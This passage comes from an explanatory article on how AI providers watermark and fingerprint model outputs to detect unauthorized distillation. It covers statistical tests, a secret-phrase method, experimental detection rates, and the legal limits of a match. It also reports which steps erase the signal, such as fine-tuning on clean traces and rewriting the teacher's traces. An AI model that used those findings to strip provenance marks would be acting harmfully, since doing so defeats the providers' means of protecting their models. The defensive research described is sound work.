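The probability that an unconnected model would score this high, the p-value, is about 3 in 100,000. Xu and colleagues use a more cautious formula, $e^{-2T(G/T-\gamma)^2}$, which gives about 3 in 10,000 here. This formula also works with green-token probabilities read directly from a model with public weights.

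Both figures assume that the tokens are independent, but models repeat themselves. If the suspect often writes the same three-token phrase and its last token happens to be green, the test counts every repetition as new evidence. If the 10,000 tokens contain only as much information as 2,500 independent ones, the same 52% is only two standard deviations above chance, which an unconnected model would reach about 2% of the time. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. When the prompt itself contains watermarked text, they also ignore combinations that the suspect could have copied from it.

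Testing many models also weakens the result. If a provider tests 1,000 unconnected models at a threshold of 3 in 100,000, it has about a 3% chance of at least one false match. If it tries ten keys or sets of prompts on each model, the chance rises to about 27%. To limit that chance to 1% over those 10,000 tests, the provider would need a threshold of one in a million for each test.

The formula can also be slightly wrong for real students. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a watermark passed into a Llama-3-8B student, but control students trained on unwatermarked text triggered false alarms slightly more often than the intended 1%. The paper recommends using such controls to set the threshold.

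### Antidistillation fingerprinting

A plain watermark treats all green tokens alike, although some teach the student a preference more effectively than others. Xu and colleagues, a group that includes several of the researchers behind ADS, use a proxy student to find the effective ones. They replace the proxy's loss on a task with the probability that it will produce a green token:

$$L = \sum_{t \in S} q_t$$

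$S$ is the green list, and $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for token $t$. The sampler then favours tokens that would raise $L$ after one training step. Since $S$ changes at every position, the exact calculation would need a new gradient each time. Xu and colleagues assume that changing one logit doesn't affect the others and that all logits respond equally to training, which is exactly true if only the proxy's last layer trains. The score then simplifies to

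$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L)$$

The bracket is $1 - L$ for a green token and $-L$ for any other. The software multiplies the score by a strength $\lambda$ and adds the result to the teacher's log-probability, as in ADS. This takes one pass through the proxy per token, while ADS takes two.

If the proxy gives "So", "Next" and "Wait" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only "Next" is green, then $L$ is 0.5 and the scores are −0.1, 0.25 and −0.15. A green word with a proxy probability near zero also gets a score near zero, so the method doesn't promote it.

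The scores also fall to nearly zero where the proxy gives one token almost all the probability. Suppose the teacher gives "108" a probability of 99.9%, "108" is not green, and green tokens share half of the remaining 0.1%. A plain watermark with $\delta = 5$ would raise the chance of a different token from 0.1% to about 7%. Fingerprinting with $\lambda = 64$ would leave that chance near 0.1% if the proxy also gave "108" a probability of 99.9%. In Xu and colleagues' examples, both settings left the teacher with about 80% accuracy on GSM8K.

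Fingerprinting uses the proxy to instil a preference that doesn't matter to the trainer, who therefore has less reason to discard the data than with poisoning. When proxy and student were the same model, even a strong fingerprint barely lowered the student's accuracy. Fingerprinting therefore gives the provider evidence of distillation but doesn't stop the attacker from getting a useful student.

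The experiments used the same DeepSeek teacher and Qwen2.5-3B proxy as ADS, and the students were Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. At equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, fingerprinting lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01, which is a clear improvement but still weak support for an accusation.

In the most realistic test, the provider could read only the Llama student's text and didn't have its training data. Fingerprinting detected 55 of 100 students without flagging any of 100 controls, and the plain watermark detected 24. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The teacher's accuracy was 67% with fingerprinting and 66% with the plain watermark, both at least 20 points below what other groups measured without a defence.

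Xu and colleagues expect providers to fingerprint only the answers they send to suspected distillers. The student then trains on a mixture of fingerprinted and ordinary answers, and the signal fades as the fingerprinted share falls. At low shares, neither fingerprinting nor the plain watermark worked well. Fingerprinting still outperformed the watermark when the student trained all its parameters instead of using low-rank adaptation, and it also did better on conversation and code. At similar teacher accuracy, Xu and colleagues found fingerprinted text more coherent and less repetitive than watermarked text, but mistakes and repetition increased as the fingerprint was made stronger. They judged this from examples and did not have raters score the text.

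### A secret phrase

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tests a watermark that doesn't depend on counting tokens. A second model rewrites 10% of the traces and hides a meaningless statement in them, such as "x137 = 666". The provider later prompts the suspect model with "x137 =" and checks whether it answers "666". The table shows how often this worked in 100 trials per student, and includes an undistilled model to measure false alarms.

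| Student | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms with 5 / 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% / 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% / 0% |

The trials used different random prompts, not 100 separately trained students, so they give little evidence of how much detection varies between training runs. An older method that replaces words with synonyms detected at least 94% of the students with five queries, but it also raised false alarms in at least 76% of the trials on undistilled models.

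A plain green-list watermark failed on both Llama students in this test, but it needs far more text than 20 answers provide.

The phrase stayed detectable when the attacker paraphrased the traces, deleted the tokens around every equals sign or used a training method designed to remove watermarks. Paraphrasing made it easier to detect, and all three attacks lowered the student's accuracy. But the attackers in these tests didn't know the phrase. A provider that reveals it as evidence can't use it again, since the next attacker can search for it. The phrase may also confuse customers who see x137 mentioned in a solution to an arithmetic problem.

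### What further training does to the signal

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) developed a test that doesn't assume that tokens are independent. They generate teacher text under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. For each key, they use a fixed probe model to compute the text's average gradient, the direction in which training on that text would push the probe. They do the same with the suspect's answers, remove the directions that ordinary models share, and rank the keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's.

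If the suspect has no connection to the watermark, the real key is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.001. The suspect's repetitions affect the real key and the decoys alike. But with 1,000 keys the p-value can't go below 0.001, so a provider that tests thousands of models needs many more decoys and has to generate teacher text for each.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students of 24 types, with up to 8.2 billion parameters, on watermarked mathematics traces. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Counting tokens detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. They conclude that a student can escape detection only by failing to learn the task, but Qwen3-8B-Base scored 87% on GSM8K after distillation, and the test detected only 24%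 of these students with the three-token watermark.

The next table gives detection rates for Qwen2.5-3B students with the three-token watermark. The false-alarm rate is 1%, so a detection rate near 1% is no better than chance.

| Condition | Students detected |
|---|---|
| No later changes | 95% |
| Compression to 8 bits per parameter | 99% |
| Teacher sampled at temperature 0.5 | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | 93% |
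| Fine-tuning on clean multilingual mathematics | 4% |
| Fine-tuning on clean code and science traces | 1% |
| Suspect tested with chat prompts | 1% |
| At most 10% of training traces watermarked | about 1% |

Fine-tuning the student on 1,900 clean code and science traces hid the watermark with little harm to the student's performance. Its score rose 2.4 points on GSM8K and fell 2.6 on MATH-500. Rewriting the teacher's traces before distillation also hid the watermark from a test that uses only answers.

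A negative test result doesn't prove that a model is not a student. The test still recognised students after reinforcement learning, but this may not hold in practice, because that training moved the weights only about a hundredth as far as the fine-tuning did, and a laboratory would usually train much longer. The test also has to use the right subject, since it missed students trained on mathematics traces when it used chat prompts.

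Public weights help the provider a great deal. A test that used the student's weights and the traces it had trained on still detected 95% of students after the code and science fine-tuning. A provider rarely has those traces, but its logs may contain some.

### What a match proves

A valid match shows that text generated with the provider's key influenced the suspect model. It doesn't show who collected the text, whether they broke the terms of service or how much the model gained from it.

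The text may also have arrived indirectly. If a provider watermarks everything, people will post marked text on websites and in code repositories, and other companies will collect it when they scrape the web. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who use ChatGPT for tasks they are paid to do themselves, which can put its text into a dataset without the buyer's knowledge. Such explanations are harder to exclude when a test is sensitive enough to detect 5% watermarked data. The provider could use a separate key for accounts it already suspects, so that a match would point to their traffic, but it would still have to rule out that those accounts published or sold the text.

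The accused company can't check the result without the key. An independent auditor could run the test with decoys, and the provider could register its key beforehand to show that it didn't pick one to fit the suspect. Xu and colleagues note on a poster that companies accused of distillation also lack ways to clear themselves. These tests can't yet clear them, because a watermarked model that has since been trained further looks much like one that never had a watermark.

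Detection comes after the student has learned, so it deters distillation only if the trainer expects a penalty. Suppose a test detects 45% of students and one detection in ten leads to a sanction. The trainer then faces a 4.5% risk of a sanction, and the penalty would have to exceed about 22 times the gain to make distillation a loss on average. A domestic company might face a court award that large, but a foreign laboratory might lose nothing.

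A company may also never release the student and only use it internally, for example to write code or generate training data for another model. The provider then can't query the student and has to rely on its own request logs, although a released model trained on the student's outputs might carry a fainter watermark.
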